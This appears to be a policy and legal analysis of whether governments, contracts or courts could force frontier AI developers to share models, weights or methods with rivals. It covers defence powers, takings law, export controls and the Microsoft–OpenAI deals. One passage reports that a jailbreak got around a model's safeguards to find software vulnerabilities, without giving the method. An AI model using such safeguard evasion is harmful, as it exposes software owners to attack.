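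When the order expired in early February, at least two suppliers stopped deliveries and one sued for payment (Oil & Gas Journal, *With gas supply halted, Pacific Gas & Electric warns of 'serious' shortage*, 2001). The Senate Banking Committee complained in a statement that the government had forced companies to sell to a buyer they would have refused, with no guarantee of payment. The order is also a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because it relied partly on a separate gas statute and on a part of the Defense Production Act that deals only with energy.

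A rival AI developer might benefit from the Act through a defence contract. Commerce Department rules require a company filling a priority order to pass the priority on to its suppliers. If the Pentagon placed such an order with xAI for a military model, xAI could try to apply the same priority when buying access to Claude to write the training code.

The rules normally let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply the service or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could raise both objections, and for the second it would argue that its competing-use clause is one of its regular terms. The Commerce Department can override both.

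Allocation has tighter rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, the department can allocate resources only if priority orders would not meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and companies may not raise their prices in response. An allocation order could require developers to move chips from their own research to a defence contractor's work, and the department would probably have to spread that burden among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

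The powers may also lapse soon. A stopgap funding law signed in early September extended the Act only until December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but limit these powers to declared emergencies and natural disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April and that the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

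### The threat against Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude anyway, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

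Amodei refused. DW reported that he called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

The Pentagon never invoked the Act. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Both courts were reviewing the government's decision to stop using Claude, and no court has ruled on whether the government could force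 Anthropic to supply it.

Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the model and its weights were unchanged. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone on those terms. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. Some agencies believe they can compel a company to make things it does not normally supply, but the Act does not clearly grant that power, and courts are wary of reading sweeping powers into unclear statutes.

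The same reasoning applies to a rival that the government wants to help. An order for ordinary API access would be the easiest to defend. An order for Fable without its filter on AI research would be harder to defend, although the government could point out that the weights are the same and that Anthropic sells Opus 5 without such a filter. An order for a model kept for internal use, or for a copy of the weights, would require a service or product that Anthropic has never supplied. In every case, the government would also have to explain why national defence required helping that particular rival.

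A threat to use the Act may still work without a court's approval. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before anyone tested the law in court.

The Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for defence purposes, and this power does not expire on December 11. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use one to share a model for securing critical infrastructure, for example, without the antitrust risk that Singh saw in Project Glasswing.

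### Why compulsory patent licences do not reach weights

A compulsory licence is permission from the state to use protected technology against the owner's will, usually for payment. In US law, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code comes close to this. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, the owner cannot stop it and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same applies when a private company uses the invention for the government and with the government's consent. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of the antibiotic Cipro, and its maker, Bayer, cut the price.

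Section 1498 would protect a rival from patent suits only over work it did for the government. If xAI used a patented training method to build a military model with the Pentagon's consent, the patent owner would have to claim payment from the government. The owner could still sue xAI for using the method in its commercial models.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they made with federal research money. It also gives the agency that funded the research march-in rights, which allow it to make the owner license the invention to other companies in certain cases, for example if the owner is not putting it to practical use or is not meeting a health or safety need. Agencies received several petitions over the price of medicines, but by 2025 none had used the power. Private investors pay for most frontier training, so few of the relevant inventions would qualify.

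The larger obstacle is that a patent licence is only a promise not to sue. An inventor must publish a working description to get a patent, so a competitor usually knows how the invention works and lacks only permission to use it. Google, for instance, has a patent on the transformer, but anyone can read the paper that introduced it. A licence would not give a rival Google's trained weights, data, or records of failed experiments.

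Anthropic protects its weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret, so permission to use them would not help a rival that doesn't have them. Section 1498 also covers copyright, but not trade secrets. A law would have to order the owner to hand over the weights or know-how, and the owner could then claim compensation under the Constitution.

### Payment for a secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when a new law let the EPA use the data to evaluate competitors' applications.

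The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms when it applied. The Court also accepted that helping competitors enter the market was a public purpose. It refused to block the programme in advance because Monsanto could sue for payment afterwards.

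An order to hand over Anthropic's existing weights or methods would therefore probably require compensation. Suppose a training method would earn its owner $3 billion over the following year if no one else had it, but only $1 billion if a rival did. The owner could claim about $2 billion. Competition would push prices down, so the rival might gain much less than that. If the rival's fee were based on its gain, taxpayers might have to pay the rest.

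Congress could reduce the cost by legislating in advance that any developer seeking approval to release a model after a certain date must accept an access duty. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited this approach. The Court held that the government could not demand part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of letting them sell the rest, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, so a developer of a model that could help make biological weapons would find it harder to rely on *Horne*.

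States face similar limits. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked the law because it would destroy the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

The Constitution protects owners more strictly against physical access to their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that the rule was a taking even though the visits were temporary. A law that let a rival's engineers work inside Anthropic's offices or install equipment in its data centres would face the same objection.

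Requests sent over an API are less clearly a physical intrusion. The Court also distinguished farms from businesses open to the public, such as shopping centres. A developer that sells API access to almost anyone resembles a shopping centre, while one that keeps a model for its own staff has a better claim to be like the farm.

Even if compelling API access were a taking, a fair price would usually satisfy the Constitution. Congress had required electricity companies to let cable and telecoms companies attach lines to their poles. In *Gulf Power v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this was a taking but upheld the law because the pole owners had a way to obtain compensation.

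### Free-speech claims

A developer might also argue that an access duty violates the First Amendment. Rozenshtein raises this argument about forced retraining. If a company expresses its values through how it trains a model, an order to remove those values could compel it to express others. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle reaches.

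The argument is weaker against a duty to supply an unchanged model to one more customer. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that made federal funding depend on giving military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court upheld the law because it regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to criticise the military. Anthropic would likewise remain free to say it disapproved of a rival it had to supply.

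Requiring a developer to write new explanations of its training methods could raise a separate problem of compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A court would probably be more willing to require a description of how to keep a large training run stable, because that is much less controversial. Transferring existing records would avoid most of the difficulty.

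### The pesticide-data law as a model

After the changes that led to *Monsanto*, the pesticide statute became the closest working example of a paid right to use a competitor's secret information. A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and the safety studies can take years. A later applicant can rely on studies that a competitor has already submitted. It works as follows:

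1. The company that submitted the data for a new active ingredient has ten years of exclusive use.
2. After that, others can rely on the data if they offer to pay for it. This duty to pay lasts until 15 years after the data was submitted.
3. If the companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration.
4. The EPA does not hold up the new registration while they settle the price.

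The applicant can cite its competitor's studies without seeing them, because the agency already has them and takes them into account. This resembles API access to a model more than a transfer of weights, because the user benefits from material that someone else keeps.

Letting access begin before the parties agree on a price would be particularly useful for AI, because even a short dispute could outlast a model's lead. The ten years of exclusivity would be far too long for AI. If Anthropic kept releasing a new Fable model about every 77 days, the average of the last two gaps between releases, it would release 47 in that time.

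The statute gives arbitrators no formula for the price. In one early case, they made the newcomer pay half the cost of the tests and a royalty on its sales. A model that speeds up research would be harder to value. Arbitrators could start from the cost of training, but the seller's main loss would be its lead over the buyer.

A developer could also avoid such a scheme by using a model only for its own research, since it might then never apply for approval to sell it. A pesticide maker cannot lawfully sell a product without registering it, so it has to accept the terms. To cover models used only internally, Congress would have to regulate internal deployment as well as release.

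The closest AI equivalent of the pesticide law would cover safety tests. If Congress required approval for new models, a small developer could pay to rely on a larger developer's studies, such as those measuring how well a type of filter stops requests about biological weapons. But models differ from one another much more than two batches of the same chemical do, so developers would have to repeat many of the tests.

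### How the government has restricted access since June

So far the US government has mostly used its influence to limit who gets advanced models. On June 12, 2026, officials ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US nationals. According to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026), the order covered Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign.

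The government acted after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that let users search for software vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic had built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic reportedly recorded the company's agreement to work with the government on future releases.

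OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted these partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making such arrangements permanent.

These decisions came shortly after an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Albergotti describes a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. Just Security points out that the order creates no compulsory licensing and the administration would need statutory authority to impose it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the scheme had become involuntary in practice by the end of June.

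In July the government reportedly went further and began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two unnamed people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of its similar scheme, Daybreak. The White House denied that it approves releases by private companies. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that it also called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

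The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that an advance preview largely excluded developers of open-source models. The largest companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not seen. The text was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early December, developers were working to meet the White House's year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors.

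None of these measures requires a developer to supply a competitor. But an official who can remove a company from a list of early users can probably also ask the developer to add a competitor. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release might find it hard to refuse, even though the competitor would have no right to sue over a refusal.

### Sharing under export controls

An access duty would have to fit with rules that bar some people from receiving the same technology. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt from this rule, but an order limiting access to US nationals, as the June one reportedly did, would exclude them too.

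Suppose a rival in California has 200 researchers, and export rules bar 80 of them from using a model. Anthropic could supply the other 120 and comply with both the export rules and a duty to share the model. But a business often sends all its requests through one account, and Anthropic cannot see which engineer wrote each one. The rival would have to give each researcher a separate login, check their nationality and keep records. It would also need to know whether the 80 were allowed to read code that the model wrote for their colleagues.

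If export rules change, Anthropic can cut off API access, but it could not take back weights or training methods. A law that required developers to transfer weights or methods would therefore have to make them get export approval first.

A rival based abroad may need permission for all its staff. If the European Commission ordered Anthropic to supply Mistral, a French developer, while the US government forbade it, Anthropic could not obey both. It would probably argue in Europe that the American ban justified its refusal. The Commission might at least expect Anthropic to apply for a licence and to resume supply as soon as it could, as Anthropic did with Fable on July 1.

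US export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, so a duty to publish a model's weights could avoid the controls that apply to a confidential transfer to one vetted laboratory. A government worried about foreign access would probably want to close that gap. To do so, Congress would need to change the export rules or exclude the most dangerous models from the duty.

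The sample neutrality statute resolves only part of this conflict, because it lets a provider refuse companies on export-control lists, while the June order restricted people by nationality, whoever employed them. Congress could add that no access duty applies where export law forbids supply, and require developers to apply promptly for any licence they need. The statute should also cover licences for a developer's own foreign staff. If the government let Anthropic's French researchers use a restricted model but not French researchers at a rival with equally good security, the export rules would widen Anthropic's lead.

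## Sharing required by contract

A contract requires OpenAI to share much of its technology with Microsoft, which also builds its own models. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, supplied its computing power for years, and received rights to use what OpenAI developed. It can rely on those rights without proving that OpenAI has a monopoly or persuading a government to act.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models and research

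OpenAI and Microsoft's early agreements did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the exclusion to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's definition was too imprecise for a commercial contract. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed instead that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

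OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in October 2025. As OpenAI (2025) describes them, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts confirmed a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, whichever came first.

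The research rights also include models that OpenAI intends only for internal deployment or research. Competition law and the sample neutrality statute are hard to apply to a model that its developer never sells, but this contract expressly covers such models. Otherwise, the research category excludes model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to the excluded items whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

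Under the October terms, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's methods and internal models just when they became most valuable. OpenAI would also have had a reason to declare AGI early, which is probably why Microsoft wanted a panel to verify any declaration.

The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above what developers were then using to train leading models. A legislature could similarly let a rival use shared technology only for training runs up to a certain size.

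In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement once more, as Microsoft (2026) announced.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods and internal-only models | Rights through 2030, or until the panel confirms AGI | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

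OpenAI can now license its models to other companies too, but it does not have to. The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right about the payments, but the phrase does not show whether reaching AGI would still end Microsoft's research rights, and neither company has said publicly whether it would.

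Microsoft uses the intellectual property it has licensed from OpenAI. On an earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower the cost of running its products.

### Access rights in three partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three such deals: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. The agency's staff used their power to demand internal documents about the deals, and collected evidence until September 2024. They anonymised most of what they published, so readers usually cannot tell which company had which right. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

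More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with a right to test or commercialise it. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn to develop frontier models until its own became competitive. Early in one relationship, possible forms of collaboration included sharing insights into pretraining algorithms. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

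At least one cloud company could also see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. An ordinary customer who did that would probably break the competing-use clause in the developer's standard terms.

Some contracts required equal treatment, much as the proposed neutrality laws would. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud service at parity with those on its own API, so it could not release a new model before the partner had it or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. This term is fairly easy to enforce, because the partner can compare release dates and test both versions. Like the neutrality statute, though, it would probably not cover a model used only for research.

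Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models that may compete with their partners' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore been willing to do business with rivals on terms they refuse to others. FTC staff estimated that the three cloud companies had invested about $24 billion by early 2025. The companies also held shares or rights to profits in the developers, so they gained when the developers did well. A rival that got access through a court order would have no such stake, and the developer would have more reason to fear how it used the technology.

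### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised, without payment, to help a competitor. It said it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

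The charter's promise of assistance would cover a rival that Microsoft's contract does not help, but it lacks the features that make Microsoft's rights usable. Microsoft is a named recipient with defined rights and end dates, and the October terms gave an outside panel the job of deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. The charter does not define assistance, which could mean anything from advice to a transfer of staff, chips and weights. OpenAI would also decide whether a project was safety-conscious and close enough to success. If Anthropic asked for help, OpenAI could reply that it was at least as close to AGI as Anthropic was.

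OpenAI later cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems, and says the company must be prepared to update its positions. OpenAI kept the old charter on its website, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise.

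### Who could enforce a published promise

American courts normally enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return for it and its terms are definite enough to apply. A rival that only read the charter gave OpenAI nothing, and a promise to work out the details later is often too vague to enforce. The rival could argue instead that it reasonably relied on the promise, for example by turning down an investor because it expected OpenAI's help. That argument also requires a clear promise, and few laboratories would take such a risk because of a statement on a web page.

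OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of such a company sue over that duty. Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025, easily enough to qualify, but it would be very unlikely to go to court to make OpenAI help a competitor. The charter has been more useful for protecting OpenAI's directors. In the operating agreement of its earlier for-profit arm, OpenAI warned investors that the charter's principles took precedence over profit, so an investor would have struggled to complain if OpenAI had kept its promise to help a competitor.

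State attorneys general can act when a charity misuses its assets, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Either could argue that the nonprofit foundation controlling OpenAI must honour the charter as part of its mission. The foundation would probably reply that its mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and that the charter describes one strategy for doing so.

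Elon Musk, a donor who helped found OpenAI and now runs the rival developer xAI, has already tried a related claim, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims in May, after two hours of deliberation, because he had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any duty to its donors. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge had twice refused to end the case before trial because of its timing, so a donor's claim can reach trial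 even when its timing is disputed.

A suit over the assistance promise would raise the same timing problem. The plaintiff would probably argue that the time limit for suing began to run when OpenAI refused to help. OpenAI might argue that it began in April 2026, when its new principles left out the promise.

### Conditions on public money

A government that buys from a developer or funds it can ask for access in return. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, its rights to software depend on who paid to develop it. If the Pentagon pays the whole cost of developing software for its own needs, it normally gets unlimited rights, including the right to give the code to another company. If it shares the cost with the contractor, it can normally let other contractors use the code for government work, and it gets unlimited rights after five years. For commercial software developed with private money,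 it usually accepts the same licence as other customers.

Claude, GPT and Gemini are commercial products, so an ordinary government purchase does not give the government the right to share them with a rival. The Pentagon could negotiate for broader rights, but it has limited leverage. Its contract with Anthropic was worth about 0.4% of the company's annualised revenue in June 2026, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even under threat.

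Computing power can come with conditions too. In 2024 the European Commission awarded four companies €1 million and 8 million hours on public supercomputers to train AI models. It expected them either to release the models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. These small companies accepted the terms because they needed the computers. A frontier developer would give up its methods only for something much larger, such as a power supply or a data-centre site that it could not get elsewhere.

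Owning shares does not in itself give a government access to technology. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no right to information. But the government got an option to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. A government investing in an AI developer could use a similar option to penalise the developer for withholding a model from vetted researchers. The government would still need a separate licence, as Microsoft did, to obtain the technology.

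Developers have also agreed to let governments test their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were for safety research and did not give competitors access to the models.

### What a court could order

Suppose a start-up pays $10 million for a year's use of a developer's internal research model, and the developer cuts it off after six months. A court could easily order a refund of $5 million. The start-up may claim that its next product would have earned $100 million, but to recover lost profits it must prove them with reasonable certainty, which is difficult for a product that does not exist.

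The two sides could avoid this argument by agreeing in advance on the damages owed, such as $1 million for each week without access. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the amount was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it was a penalty. A developer with tens of billions in revenue might pay rather than share the model. If its lead were worth $3 million a week, it would still be $2 million a week better off breaking the contract.

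The start-up might prefer specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts grant this when money would not be an adequate substitute. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), Amoco had agreed to supply propane to housing developments in Missouri and then stopped. A federal appeals court ordered it to continue, because the buyer probably could not find another long-term supplier. An order to restore API access would be similar if no comparable model were available to buy.

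Courts are much more reluctant to supervise a continuing relationship. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket in an English shopping centre closed although its lease required it to stay open for about another 19 years. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to make it reopen, partly because judges might have to keep deciding whether it was running the shop properly. An order to teach a rival how to train models would be even harder to supervise, because engineers could attend every meeting and still leave out important details. Courts also generally will not force individuals to work for someone against their will.

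The parties can rely less on cooperation by using escrow, in which a neutral company holds software and releases it when an agreed event occurs. A developer could deposit its weights and training records, and a panel could decide when the recipient was entitled to them. The developer would have to update the deposit with each new model, and the escrow company would become another target for thieves.

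Large partners usually renegotiate before a judge rules. In February 2026 Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence remained unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft made the licence non-exclusive.

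### Organisations with little to offer

A university cannot renegotiate in this way, because it has nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic badly needs. Other companies' contracts can leave the university worse off. FTC staff found that several partnerships restricted the developer's ability to share benefits with outside companies. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power.

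Academics therefore depend largely on what companies choose to give. When the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot scheme for shared AI resources in 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the effects of AI on society. The full $1 million would last one person about 417 days at the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher used in October 2026.

Universities could pool their money to buy access, or a government could negotiate for them, though they might be unable to enforce a contract that the government made. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics and hospitals. The county, which ran some of these facilities, sued the drug makers for allegedly overcharging. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, because Congress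 had left enforcement to the federal government. If a federal contract required an AI developer to give researchers access, the researchers would have the same difficulty enforcing it unless Congress or the contract clearly gave them the right to sue.

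## Whether compelled sharing helps or harms innovation

A statute could give universities and small laboratories access to models that they cannot negotiate themselves. More people could then build on an expensive model, but developers might have less reason to make the next one. Economists have measured both effects where governments forced companies to share patents or telephone lines. In two well-studied cases, other companies invented more after they gained the right to use a competitor's patents, but forced sharing of telephone networks probably reduced investment.

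### The case for sharing

Once a developer has trained a model, other laboratories can use it for roughly what it costs to run. Without access, each laboratory has to develop its own research assistant, and several pay for much the same work. Outsiders may also try ideas that the owner's staff would not. A university group could use Fable to test a training method that Anthropic considers unpromising, or one that would make Anthropic's products less valuable.

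A temporary lead could also become a lasting one. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) find that economies of scale and scope may concentrate the AI industry further, and they examine the risk that the market will tip towards one company. A model that speeds up AI research would add to this risk if its owner could use it to build a better model before rivals caught up, though nobody has yet shown that exclusive access widens a lead in this way.

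Secure access might encourage customers to invest too. Investors have less reason to fund a start-up that could lose its main supplier as soon as it succeeds.

Supporters of access also point to the field's history of open research. Ng, for example, cited Google's paper on the transformer. The paper shows how much a field can gain from one published method, but Google chose to publish it. Nobody knows whether Google would have funded the work if the law had required it to share the results.

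### Investment, free-riding and computing power

A developer pays for research before it knows what will work. Suppose it spends $1 billion on each of three projects and only one succeeds. If rivals can then use the result at a price based on the cost of the successful project, the price does not cover the $2 billion spent on the other two. Rivals would also have an incentive to wait and see what works instead of taking the risk themselves.

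A developer has little time to recover the cost of a frontier model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a frontier model loses market share at a rate of 2.56 log points a year in its first year, which would leave it with about 8% of its starting share (e^−2.56 ≈ 0.08). Newer models from rivals account for four-fifths of the loss. A duty to share in the first few months would therefore affect the period when the developer earns most of its money from the model.

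Less investment would not necessarily be bad for society. Developers earn part of a new model's revenue by taking customers from slightly older models, so they may spend more on developing new models than the improvements are worth to society.

Free-riding means benefiting from someone else's investment without paying a fair share of it. The most direct way to free-ride in AI is distillation. If a rival could use it to recover most of a model's value, even paid API access would undercut the owner.

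*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that copying answers achieves this much. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A copy trained on the original's answers doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes, so it does badly on long tasks. The original's intermediate reasoning would be more useful training material, but an access duty need not cover it. Developers also slow down accounts that seem to be extracting answers automatically, and an access law would have to let developers keep doing this.

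Distillation is probably a poor way to reproduce an AI research assistant, because much AI research consists of long tasks. But a rival can benefit without copying the model, for example by using it to write training code. The rival is free-riding if it pays only the cost of running it, because it then contributes nothing to the research that produced the model.

Forced supply also uses chips that the owner needs. Under Kwa's formula, which gives computing power a weight of 0.45, a developer that lost a fifth of its research computing would slow down by about 10% (0.8^0.45 ≈ 0.90), unless the fees let it buy more chips quickly. Patent licences don't use up the owner's resources in this way, because any number of companies can use an invention at once.

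### Bell's patents after 1956

The Bell System dominated American telephone service and made its own equipment. To settle an antitrust suit in 1956, it agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, to almost anyone without charge. The settlement also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age, in the same technical field and with the same number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more often than expected from the comparison group.

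Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. General Electric and three other large companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell did not cite its patents more, so a general boom in electronics is an unlikely explanation. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

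Yet Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit concerned. Bell's local telephone companies bought from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again report a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

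An AI laboratory with access to a rival's model could face a similar problem if it lacked chips or customers. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj call these complementary assets, and they expect competition in generative AI to depend on who has them and on whether companies can control the knowledge they produce.

Bell built on its own patents less after the settlement, but the drop was less than a third of the increase among other companies. Bell also maintained its research spending. This is weak evidence of how AI developers would respond, because regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investment, and Bell did not compete in the industries that gained most from its patents. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. A duty to supply every new model to direct competitors would give a developer more reason to cut back on research than Bell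 had.

### German patents after the First World War

During the First World War, the US government confiscated German-owned American patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed many of them to American firms at below-market rates. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms took licences with nearly 7,000 in which they did not. They estimate that licensing increased American invention by about 20%. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such gain.

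The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out essential know-how. In 1923 a skilled American chemist could not make a gout drug by following the confiscated German patents. The German company BASF had withheld critical details of its process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

Providing access through an API would avoid this delay, since a customer can use a model without knowing how to train one. A duty to share written training methods might not avoid it, unless the owner's staff also had to explain them. After eight years, any model the methods described would be long obsolete.

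*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) studied nearly 80,000 German chemical patents and found that the licences encouraged German inventors rather than discouraging them. After 1918, German inventors applied for 28% more patents in fields where Americans had taken licences, relative to other fields. Some of the extra patents were probably of low value, but the increase was still 17% among patents that their owners paid to renew for at least five years.

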